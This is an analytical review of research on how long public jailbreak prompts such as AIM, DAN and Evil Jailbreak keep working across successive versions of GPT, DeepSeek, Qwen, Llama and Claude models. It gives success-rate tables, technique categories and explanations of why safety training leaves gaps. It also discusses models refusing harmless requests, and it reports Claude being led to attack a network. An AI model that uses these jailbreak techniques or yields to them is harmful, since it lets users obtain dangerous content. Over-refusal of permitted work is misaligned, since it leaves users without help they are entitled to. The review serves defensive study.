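Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested a single prompt, AIM, on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AIM is a role-play prompt that had more user votes than any other on Jailbreak Chat. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and tested the March and June 2023 versions of each model. They set the temperature to 0.1 and labelled every response by hand.

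| Model and version | Without a jailbreak prompt | With AIM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 2% | 100% | 98 points |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8% | 96% | 88 points |
| GPT-4, March | 21% | 78% | 57 points |
| GPT-4, June | 5% | 31% | 26 points |

These measurements isolate the prompt's effect better than those of the two larger studies. The models refused most of the questions when asked without AIM, so nearly all the success with AIM is due to the prompt. On GPT-3.5, AIM worked almost perfectly in both months, and the difference of four questions in 100 could easily be chance. On GPT-4, its success rate fell by more than half in about three months. Part of that drop happened because GPT-4 had become more cautious in general, as it also answered fewer of the questions without AIM in June. But the increase due to AIM also shrank, from 57 percentage points to 26.

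Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in the June update. But they also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following many kinds of user instructions, including harmless ones about the format of an answer, which allows a different explanation. A jailbreak prompt is a long list of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely should be harder to jailbreak even if nobody has tried to make it safer.

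The evidence that GPT-4 got worse at following instructions is weaker than it looks. In the most dramatic example, it followed a formatting instruction in 99.5% of cases in March and 0.5% in June, but the June version's usual mistake was to capitalise a letter. In another test, GPT-4 was told not to say "sorry" when answering sensitive questions. It complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June, but that drop could be either a cause or a result of more refusals. Poorer instruction-following also can't explain what happened to GPT-3.5 in November, because a model that ignored the jailbreak prompt would still have answered the simple sum.

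### Where the three tests agree

| Test | What counts as success | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | An answer to a single attempt, averaged over 55 prompts | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Takemoto, GPT-3.5 | An answer with at least one of 24 prompts | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | An answer with AIM | 100% | 96% | not tested |
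| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 | An answer with AIM | 78% | 31% | not tested |

In all three tests, public prompts still worked on the June version of GPT-3.5. In the two tests that continued to November, success declined further, and the prompts had little success on serious requests. This evidence is reasonably strong because the researchers used different prompts, judges and ways of counting.

The two studies disagree about how the decline happened. Shen and colleagues found almost no change up to June and then a collapse, while Takemoto found two drops of similar size, 11 points and then 15. Takemoto's June drop is too large to be chance with 390 questions. The counting method is also unlikely to explain it, because it should have made Takemoto's rates fall more slowly than the averages did. The June update may have affected milder questions or particular families more than others, but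 neither study reports enough detail to tell.

All the tests used snapshots, so they don't show what happened in the ChatGPT app. A typical user may have seen these prompts fail there weeks or months before 6 November.

A prompt can also last longer on one of a company's models than on another. With a threshold of 50%, AIM had failed on GPT-4 by June but still worked on GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues' data include a family of prompts with "aim" among its most characteristic words, which presumably contains this prompt and its variants. The family first appeared on 11 March 2023, and people were still posting prompts from it on 7 December, almost six months after the June version of GPT-4.

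## Do blocked prompts stay blocked in later versions and on other chatbots?

A jailbreak prompt that fails on one version of a chatbot may work on a later one, because an update can weaken a model's resistance. Liu, Cong and colleagues found cases of this when they ran automated jailbreak methods on successive models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba (*Robustness Over Time*, 2026). A fix by one company does not protect another company's chatbot. In early 2025, testers jailbroke a new Chinese model with a prompt that no longer worked on GPT-4.

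### Ten versions of three OpenAI models

Liu and colleagues asked each version forbidden questions from the set published with *JailbreakRadar*, first plainly and then with jailbreaks from three automated methods. GPTFuzz randomly varies templates written by people, while PAIR and TAP use language models to write and improve prompts. GPT-4 judged the responses, with instructions to count even an incomplete answer as a successful jailbreak. The table gives the share of questions that each version refused, averaged over three runs.

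| Model and version | No jailbreak | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
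| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP best, which is consistent with the sharp drop in the success of public prompts on that version. The January 2024 version lost about three quarters of the improvement against GPTFuzz and all of it against PAIR and TAP. It still refused 97.5% of the questions asked without a jailbreak, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the loss.

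Developers who used the general name gpt-3.5-turbo skipped the November version, and their protection against PAIR and TAP was almost the same before and after the switch to the January version.

Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was no more cautious about plain forbidden questions in November than in June, but Liu and colleagues found that its refusal rate for such questions rose from 71.3% to 100%. The two teams used different questions and different judges, so both may be right about their own set. Still, the conflict leaves some doubt about whether the November safeguard reacted only to jailbreak prompts.

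GPT-4 became more resistant in two steps up to January 2024, but the April version refused only 13.7% of the GPTFuzz attempts, the lowest share of any GPT-4 version. It also refused PAIR and TAP attempts less often than the January version, but only by 4.7 and 6.8 percentage points. Its refusal rates for those two methods had standard deviations of three to four points across the three runs, so these smaller drops could be due to chance. Developers who requested GPT-4 without specifying a version got the June 2023 one, which was the weakest of the four against PAIR and TAP.

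Each new version of GPT-4o resisted every jailbreak method better than the one before. Liu and colleagues expected this because jailbreaks had become a prominent topic in 2024. Their overall conclusion that newer versions are no more robust than their predecessors is therefore too broad for jailbreaks. However, the first GPT-4o version refused only 10.6% of the PAIR attempts, while the GPT-4 version released about a month earlier refused 63.4%. Even the last GPT-4o version tested refused far fewer than that GPT-4 version. OpenAI's progress against PAIR and TAP in GPT-4 evidently didn't carry over to GPT-4o.

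### Why would a newer version resist less?

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the models did ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The November version of GPT-3.5 was by far the worst, classifying 18.9% of the unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 87.4% for the June version and 74.2% for the January one. This was partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

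The version that was hardest to jailbreak was also the worst at following instructions. By January, the model had regained some of its ability to follow instructions and lost some of its resistance to jailbreaks. One explanation is that OpenAI's work to restore the model's usefulness also weakened its resistance. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems caused the poor classification results. Their evidence is an OpenAI announcement about GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build, but the announcement contains little information about the snapshot.

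They then tried to reproduce the trade-off on a model they could train, Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained it further on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour. Its refusal rate rose from 13.7% to 43.8% against GPTFuzz, from 16.9% to 86.3% against PAIR and from 15.6% to 90.6% against TAP. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 83.8% to 52.2%, and it did worse on two of the other four tasks. It improved on the remaining two, where it had scored under 6% before the extra training.

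The experiment shows that safety training can make a model less useful, which gives a provider a reason to relax it later. But the January version of GPT-3.5 could have lost its resistance for an unrelated reason, such as different training data, so the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed its safety training.

### Llama and Qwen

Among Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals of plain questions rose much faster than resistance to jailbreaks. The smallest model refused 25.0% of plain questions in version 1.5 and 90.6% in version 3. With the three jailbreak methods, its refusal rates were 11.9% to 17.5% in version 1.5 and 13.7% to 18.8% in version 3. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, refused 21.9% of plain questions in version 1.5 and 91.9% in version 2.5. Jailbreaks from PAIR and TAP would have worked more often on the newer version, however, because its refusals fell from 34.8%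 to 14.9% with PAIR and from 35.6% to 20.6% with TAP.

Meta's Llama models show no clear trend. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the smallest chat model became more resistant to PAIR and TAP but less resistant to GPTFuzz. The largest became slightly more resistant to GPTFuzz and PAIR but less resistant to TAP.

Liu and colleagues also included base models, which Meta has trained to continue text but not to converse or refuse. Some were scored as refusing more often than the chat models. For the smallest Llama 2, the refusal rate on PAIR attempts was 88.8% for the base version and 43.1% for the chat version. This is probably because the scoring counts any failure to answer as a refusal, and base models often produce irrelevant text. The chat versions are therefore the better comparison.

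### New jailbreaks or old ones?

These rates don't directly measure whether an old prompt still works. All three methods use algorithms to generate jailbreaks instead of simply reposting what users shared on forums, although GPTFuzz starts with templates written by people. The methods also refine their prompts using the target model's replies. Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether every version received identical prompts. If each version got its own, the rates measure only how hard it was to find a working jailbreak for that version.

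A model that is easier to jailbreak with newly generated prompts will probably also let through more of the old ones. This is especially likely when the new prompts come from GPTFuzz, whose starting templates resemble public prompts. But no result in the study shows a particular public prompt failing on one version and working again on the next.

The newest OpenAI model in the study dates from November 2024, so the results provide little evidence about 2026 models. The researchers also used the models without the ChatGPT app's system prompt and classifiers.

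### What weekly tests can show

From late January 2024, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week under their general names. They didn't have time to run every attack each week, so they repeated only the classification tasks. In some of these, they made small changes to the text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, to see whether the model would change its answer.

GPT-3.5's results changed abruptly between 12 and 19 February. With unaltered text and no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell on three of the five tasks, rose on one and stayed about the same on the last. On 16 February, OpenAI had switched the general GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. GPT-4's general name stayed on the same snapshot, and its results hardly changed. The paper dates the change in GPT-3.5's results to 2023, but this must be a misprint, since the weekly tests began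 in 2024 and the paper dates OpenAI's switch to 16 February 2024.

The weekly record shows that outsiders can detect a change of model from the answers alone. If the researchers had included a fixed set of public jailbreak prompts, they would have directly measured how the change affected those prompts.

### Why one prompt can work on several chatbots

A jailbreak prompt can work on several companies' chatbots because it exploits abilities nearly all of them share. A role-play template needs a model that follows instructions and stays in character, and companies train their chatbots to do both. A patch, however, consists of one company's training examples, classifiers or system prompt. Shen and colleagues report five prompts that worked on more than one model, with success rates of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the two models come from the same company.

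Maple and colleagues note that jailbreaks tuned to one model don't always work well on a wider range of models. A less capable model can also give a harmless answer only because the jailbreak disguises the request in a code the model can't read. A more capable successor may understand the request and answer it, unless its safety training covers that disguise. A prompt that never worked on one version could therefore start working on the next.

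### Old prompts on DeepSeek's R1

Security firms began testing R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, soon after its release in January 2025. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reported that methods "long patched" in other models still worked on R1. The clearest support comes from the threat-intelligence firm KELA, which tried a prompt known as Evil Jailbreak that tells the chatbot to play an evil confidant.

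According to KELA, the prompt in its original wording no longer worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but on R1 it produced a detailed answer about money laundering. GBHackers, a security news site, dates the prompt to 2023, so it was at least a year old when R1 came out. SecurityWeek reports that KELA also succeeded with a second persona prompt, Leo, which had stopped working on ChatGPT.

KELA illustrates the result with screenshots of individual answers. These show that the prompt could work, but measuring how often it worked would take many attempts with many questions. KELA's claim about OpenAI's models also covers only the prompt's original wording, so a reworded version might still have worked on them.

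The same SecurityWeek article covers tests by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These tests are weaker evidence about old prompts, partly because Unit 42 used three general techniques, which a tester adapts to each request, rather than fixed texts. One technique had succeeded in 65% of attempts on average across eight models only a few months earlier, so the industry had hardly patched it. The team also tested a distilled model, meaning a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. It did not test DeepSeek's website for the article, though it had no reason to expect a different result there.

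Days later, KELA found that the same persona prompts worked on Qwen 2.5-VL, a new model from Alibaba, as did Grandma, another well-known prompt, in which the chatbot plays a grandmother. Two companies had released models that were vulnerable to prompts that were already public. The results don't show whether the companies hadn't tested for these prompts or had tested and decided that a fix could wait.

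*Security Stress Test*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a later case. The FAR.AI team took a jailbreak that somebody had shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and used it unchanged on the successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it worked. They conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness. This is close to a replay test on recent models, but it covers one prompt that the testers singled out because it worked, so it can't show what share of the V3.2 prompts still work on V4-Pro.

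### Published jailbreaks on the models of 2026

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 examines more broadly how recent open-weight models respond to known techniques. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems. Maple and colleagues took all their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They implemented twelve but report results for eleven, because their automated judge could not handle the twelfth properly.

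The requests covered 11 kinds of harm, with 24 for each. The researchers began with about 12,000 requests and looked for ones that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely but most had handled safely. This gave the jailbreaks some resistance to overcome. Human reviewers then picked those that were clear and easy to combine with an attack.

Unsafe responses increased by 7.57 percentage points on average, but the change varied widely between models. The three smaller models averaged an increase of about 21 points. Given the overall average, this implies that the average change for the five larger ones was close to zero. Unsafe responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 3.3 points, while three others, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

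The kind of attack mattered too:

| Kind of jailbreak | Unsafe responses, average of the eight models |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Requests wrapped in a structured format | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text | 12.0% to 14.9% |

Role-play and templates, the category closest to DAN and most other prompts of 2023, still produced the most unsafe responses. This is good evidence that the approach still works in 2026, at least on open-weight models. The results don't show whether DAN itself still works, because MLCommons keeps the individual attacks secret so that companies can't train their models on them.

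Some attacks in the benchmark were several years old, and Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original publications. They suggest that the older models may have been easier to jailbreak and that earlier researchers defined success differently. Without numbers for each attack, readers can't tell how much the attacks had really weakened.

The results may also exaggerate the weakness of the smaller models. The researchers chose the settings for each attack by trying them on three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B. That model was later one of the three smaller models in the benchmark, and it had also helped generate the prompts for one attack. The larger models with fewer unsafe responses under attack might have recognised the jailbreak and refused everything that came with it, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do in November 2023. They might also have misunderstood the disguised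 requests, or the judge might have misread their answers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears in both the benchmark and the FAR.AI report. Published attacks didn't make its responses less safe on average, but one prompt copied from social media worked on it unchanged. An average over many jailbreaks can show no loss of safety even when one of them works, and one is enough for someone who wants a harmful answer.

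The benchmark does not track the same prompts over time. The earlier version 0.5 found an average increase of 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn that the drop to 7.57 is not direct evidence of safer models, because they had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge. They also did not test ChatGPT, Claude or any other closed model. MLCommons has kept a full record of the prompts and responses, so it could in principle run the same set on later versions. That would be a true replay test, although the prompts were adapted by researchers.

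### What "dead" can mean

A single replay test can show only that a prompt fails on one version of one model, for a given threshold and set of questions. It doesn't show whether the prompt will fail on the next version. This is easy to overlook because a prompt's working life is usually defined as ending the first time its success rate falls below the threshold.

GPTFuzz's success rates on the four versions of GPT-4, converted from refusal rates, were 79.4%, 66.2%, 46.3% and 86.3%. If these rates belonged to one fixed prompt and the threshold for working were 50%, the prompt would have stopped working in January 2024 and been working again by April. A survival curve can't show such a recovery, because it never rises. Researchers who replay old prompts should therefore report both the first version on which each prompt failed and the last on which it worked.

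A prompt is fully blocked at one provider if it fails in the app and on every model snapshot the provider still offers. To keep it blocked, the provider has to retest it on each new model. KELA said that Evil Jailbreak no longer worked on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that claim covers only two models and one wording of the prompt.

No test can show that a prompt has stopped working everywhere. It would have to include every chatbot in use and the open-weight models that people have downloaded, and a company could still release a new model the next day on which the prompt works. Evil Jailbreak, for example, worked on R1 after it had already failed on GPT-4.

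## Why did some prompts keep working for months?

Well-known jailbreak prompts from early 2023 still worked on the June version of GPT-3.5, and a few obscure ones worked on the November version. OpenAI may not have known about a prompt, or may have blocked only its wording. It may also have considered a fix too costly or not urgent. Training methods may leave a weakness that no single fix removes. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each would lead us to expect different prompts to last.

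### Prompts that few people had seen

A provider can't deliberately fix a prompt it doesn't know about, so prompts that circulate in private should last longer. According to Shen and colleagues, the Discord users who asked others not to spread prompts wanted to avoid detection. One family of prompts from Discord, which the researchers call Anarchy, took 142 days to reach Reddit. It took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites, compared with an average of 23 days for all families.

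None of the five Anarchy prompts in the replay test succeeded more than 47.7% of the time on the November snapshot. But the family was no longer private by then. It first appeared on 3 April 2023, so it reached the websites around 21 July and Reddit around 23 August, and OpenAI may have found it in one of those places before finishing the snapshot. The result is consistent with the exposure explanation but doesn't really test it.

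Two of the three prompts that still worked well in November came from Discord, but so did eight of the 16 prompts from smaller families that exceeded 0.95 in March. Three prompts picked at random from those 16 would include at least two from Discord half the time. Shen and colleagues don't give posting dates for the three November prompts, so some of them may have been new then rather than long-lived.

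The averages are slightly better evidence. By November, prompts from small families had kept about 25% of their March success rate, and prompts from the 11 largest families had kept 15%. One would expect this difference if OpenAI had concentrated on the prompts it saw most often. However, a prompt that few people copied wasn't necessarily secret.

Low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because some of the most public prompts also lasted. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested four prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the top two by votes and the top two by the site's own score on 13 April 2023. All four were easy for OpenAI to find. They combined each prompt with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. On GPT-4, AIM succeeded with 75% of the requests, two prompts that invoke a fictional developer mode succeeded with 53% and 50%, and Evil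 Confidant succeeded with none. AIM still worked almost every time on the June version of GPT-3.5.

Secrecy may matter more for jailbreaks that never become public. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, some people hoard the jailbreaks they discover so they can use them before companies close the loopholes. The report gives no figures, and hoarding adds a hidden period before a prompt is first posted rather than making it work longer afterwards.

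### One text and its family

Many prompts that seem to last for months are a series of versions that each worked for a short time. When Liu and colleagues compared versions of DAN, version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and versions 7.0, 8.6 and 9.0 each succeeded in at least 196. Someone who had saved version 5.0 would have thought DAN was failing, even though users of version 9.0 would have seen no sign of a patch.

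The listed dates don't help show whether OpenAI's bans caused the gap, because versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 all have the creation date 25 February.

A family can outlast all of its members. If version i appears aᵢ days after the first version and works for Lᵢ days, the family stops working after:

L(family) = the largest value of aᵢ + Lᵢ

Suppose users post three versions of a prompt on days 0, 50 and 100, and each works for 60 days. The family of prompts then works for 160 days without a break, although no single version works for more than 60. The provider can stop the whole family from working only by blocking new versions faster than users write them, or by blocking what the versions have in common.

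Some users did keep revising their prompts. Shen and colleagues identified 28 accounts that worked on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active user quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The growing length of the prompts may also be a sign of adaptation. Average length tended to increase from month to month, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI announced updates to ChatGPT or its models. Shen and colleagues say these updates brought stronger security features, and they link the peaks to those features. Users whose old prompts failed might well have added more instructions.

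The match in dates doesn't prove this, because OpenAI updated ChatGPT so often that a peak in almost any month would have fallen near an update. The sources of the prompts also shifted. Websites supplied more than 75% of new ones from September, so the later peaks could partly reflect what website users liked to post. Prompt length was only weakly correlated with success rate (0.156), and the correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.257).

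### Fixes that leave the weakness in place

Families of prompts can keep working like this only if a fix for one version doesn't block the next. Rewording the prompts restored some of their success against the November 2023 safeguard on GPT-3.5. Small changes in wording matter for harmless requests too. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of excessive refusal judge each request separately, so they can't show whether a paraphrase would make the model refuse a request it had answered.

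A fix can also cover a whole type of prompt and still leave the model vulnerable to other types. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3, its April 2023 model, to refuse harmful role play. Three of the four Jailbreak Chat prompts failed on every request. Wei and colleagues write that all role-play attacks failed, but their table shows the fourth prompt succeeding on 9% of requests. Claude even refused a harmless request that came with one of these prompts, much as the November version of GPT-3.5 refused to do a simple sum.

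But other kinds of attack still worked on Claude. Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks in total, and at least one succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Anthropic had apparently blocked the best-known type of public prompt without making the model resistant to jailbreaks in general. The fix completely blocked AIM, but it didn't stop someone willing to try every attack on the list.

### What safety training leaves open

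Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, the first of which they call competing objectives. Companies train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak prompt can make these goals conflict. DAN does this with a dense set of instructions for playing a character. To refuse, the model has to disobey those instructions, which it has been trained not to do.

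To test this idea, the researchers reversed the instructions in one jailbreak so that they no longer discouraged refusal. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% (eight of 32 requests) to zero, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without recognising it as one to refuse. When Wei and colleagues put requests into a common computer encoding, GPT-4 was easier to jailbreak than the less capable GPT-3.5. It answered 34% of the requests, while GPT-3.5 answered only 3%, mainly because it couldn't understand the rest.

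Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't solve either problem. As an example they use the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, the training maximises:

score = reward for responses people prefer − penalty for moving away from the original model + reward for predicting ordinary text

Only the first term trains the model to refuse. The other two keep it close to the original model, which had not learned to refuse, so some conflict remains no matter how large the model is. A more capable model can also understand requests in more ways, and safety training has to cover each of them.

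These ideas explain why jailbreaking in general has lasted, but they explain less well why a single prompt did. Once a provider knows about a prompt, it can add it to the training examples. AIM succeeded with 75% of requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3 at about the same time, though both companies used broadly similar training methods. A weakness shared by both models can't explain that gap, but it could arise if the companies had trained against different jailbreaks.

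Wei and colleagues could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only from outside, so their evidence about the training is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failures a prominent hypothesis and says the specific causes are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation.

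*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared open-weight models before and after safety training and found that they differed mainly in the first few words of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96.1% of harmful requests. Making the version without safety training begin with a refusal cut its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. Safety training can therefore appear successful while changing little except how a response begins.

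Qi and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. People who write training examples rarely show a response that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Later in training, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little practice in recovering from a harmful opening. A patch that only strengthens the opening refusal would leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

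Wei and colleagues suggest that companies may have to build human values into a model from the start of training. Qi and colleagues' account is somewhat more hopeful. They added training examples in which the model recovers from a harmful opening, and it became more resistant to several common attacks. Companies don't seem to have solved the problem since. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that most safety training methods still rely too heavily on the first few words of a response.

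### What a stricter model costs its users

A provider that knows how to block a prompt may still hesitate, because the fix could also block harmless requests. Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary ones about games, players and stories. Many of those ordinary prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character, so a filter that caught every prompt resembling DAN would probably catch many of them too.

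*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. Harmful training examples also contain a lot of harmless wording, and a model can learn to treat that wording as a reason to refuse. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this wording than the ones they accepted.

Making a chatbot refuse more harmful requests can also make it less helpful with harmless ones. *OPIUM* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B in which the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make refusal more likely. The share of harmful requests it complied with fell from 32.50% to 14.06%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fully also fell, from 56.29% to 38.36%. A gentler method raised full answers to 61.32% but lowered harmful compliance only to 27.50%, losing nearly three quarters of the safety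 gain. The harmless requests came from a set designed to test for mistaken refusals, so everyday users would see a smaller drop in full answers than these figures suggest.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares three ways of training models that reason before they answer. One rarely refused harmless requests but gave limited protection, while another refused most harmful requests and many harmless ones. The paper's own method did better on the two measures combined but also refused some harmless requests.

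Comparisons between models give a different picture. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe responses to harmful ones (r = −0.032). Four of the models show how widely the combinations varied on one of the test sets:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with unsafe responses |
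|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata badly on both, so a safer model doesn't have to be more annoying. But this doesn't show that a provider can patch a given model without making it more annoying. Good training from the start may avoid a trade-off that a hurried change to a finished model would bring. Al Hasan and Biswas also didn't test public jailbreak prompts. The results depend heavily on the requests and the scoring, since Qwen2.5-7B did far worse on both kinds of request in the *OPIUM* test.

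Liu, Cong and colleagues suspect that the November 2023 safeguard made GPT-3.5 worse at following instructions. If it did, OpenAI had a good reason to wait before introducing it.

In a more direct case, researchers at the security company LayerX found in April 2026 that a few plain sentences could get Claude to attack a computer network. They told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later, according to The Indian Express. Closing it might also stop companies from using Claude to test their own defences. The article presents this as the reason Anthropic left it open, but quotes nobody at the company confirming that. Anthropic did accept a new classifier for Fable 5 that flagged harmless coding more often, but only after the US government had restricted access to the model.

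### Topics with little enforcement

Some jailbreak prompts seemed to last because they were tested on questions that chatbots rarely refused anyway. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions without a jailbreak prompt, 25 times for each forbidden topic. It answered all 25 on political campaigning and all 25 on high-risk government decisions, but none on fraud or illegal activities. They concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its written policy on the first two topics. A jailbreak prompt tested on those topics would appear to work indefinitely, as long as it didn't stop the model from answering.

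The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also reduced jailbreak success more for some topics than for others. The success rate of Liu and colleagues' 78 prompts fell from 73% to 45% for harmful content, which includes harassment and violence, but only from 88% to 76% for fraud and deception. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was better at recognising the meaning of what it wrote, and this may have helped more with openly violent text than with a plausible business letter. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI put more effort into preventing harmful content.

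In June 2023, AIM still got GPT-3.5 to answer questions that the model nearly always refused without it. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to refuse those questions, so weak enforcement can't explain AIM's success. AIM may still have kept working partly because OpenAI cared about the topic but was in no hurry to fix the prompt.

### Which explanations can the data tell apart?

The weaknesses that Wei and colleagues describe can't by themselves explain why the prompts stopped working when they did. Those weaknesses were presumably present in both June and November 2023, yet most of the tested prompts worked on the June version of GPT-3.5 and failed on the November one. Something else must have changed, such as what OpenAI knew about the prompts, how hard it tried to block them or what methods it had for doing so.

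The data also can't separate low exposure from a narrow fix, because either would make obscure prompts work better than famous ones, as they did in November. OpenAI may never have seen the surviving prompts, or it may have seen them and built a safeguard that didn't recognise their wording. Low exposure and a narrow fix probably go together, because a safeguard trained mainly on famous prompts will recognise those best.

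It is just as hard to tell from outside whether a provider left a prompt working because a fix would cost too much or because other work had priority. In both cases the provider knows about the prompt and doesn't try to fix it. Users would see the same thing if the provider had tried and failed.

Researchers could isolate the effect of exposure by writing a set of equally effective prompts, publishing a random half and testing both halves on every later version of the chatbot. If the published half failed sooner, exposure would be the reason. But this would mean publishing working jailbreaks. Providers could answer the question more safely by disclosing when they first recorded a prompt, when they began work on a fix and how the fix affected harmless requests. This would also show whether a prompt survived because fixing it was a low priority or would have disrupted harmless requests.

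## How quickly can a defence learn to stop a new prompt?

Within hours or days of learning about a jailbreak prompt, a provider can train a classifier to block it. Retraining the chatbot usually takes much longer. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested frequent updates by running ten months of public jailbreak prompts from 2023 through a classifier that they retrained every week. Companies have since reported how long their own updates take, with some figures coming from tests on old data and others from live products.

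### Why a classifier is quicker to update

A change to a chatbot's training can affect everything it does, so the provider has to test the whole model again. According to Piet and colleagues, retraining a leading model is so expensive and slow that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

A classifier only has to decide whether a text is acceptable, and a fairly small model can do that. Piet and colleagues used a model with three billion parameters and trained it on a single Nvidia processor. The provider still has to check that a new classifier doesn't block too many harmless requests, but it can do this quickly with stored examples. If the update goes wrong, the provider can restore the old classifier without changing the chatbot.

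### Turning votes into daily use

Testing a classifier over time requires knowing which jailbreak prompts people were using each day. Providers keep their users' conversations private, so Piet and colleagues estimated this from the votes on Jailbreak Chat. The Internet Archive had 188 copies of the site's vote data from 26 February to 27 December 2023. The researchers excluded prompts that needed several turns of conversation or had no marked place for a payload, which left 76 distinct prompts.

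For each prompt they calculated the net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and filled in the days between copies by assuming steady change. They then imagined two kinds of user. Novices choose among well-known prompts, and experienced users choose whatever is gaining votes fastest:

chance that a novice picks a prompt = its net votes ÷ net votes of all prompts

chance that an experienced user picks it = its growth in net votes ÷ growth of all prompts

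Negative values count as zero. Suppose the site lists only two prompts. The old one has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while the new one has 50 and gains nine a day. A novice picks the old prompt 86% of the time, and an experienced user picks the new one 90% of the time. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 uses by drawing ten prompts for each day, with each pick equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user.

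Net votes are a better guide to a prompt's popularity than to whether it still works. The site listed the prompts with the most net votes first, so those were the easiest to find and vote for. Visitors could change their votes, but someone who had liked a prompt in March had little reason to return in July to report that it had failed. If a prompt with 1,000 net votes stopped working and then lost ten votes a day, it would take 100 days to reach zero, and the simulated novices would keep choosing it until then. The growth in votes falls sooner after a prompt stops working, but it can also fall because visitors have moved on to newer prompts.

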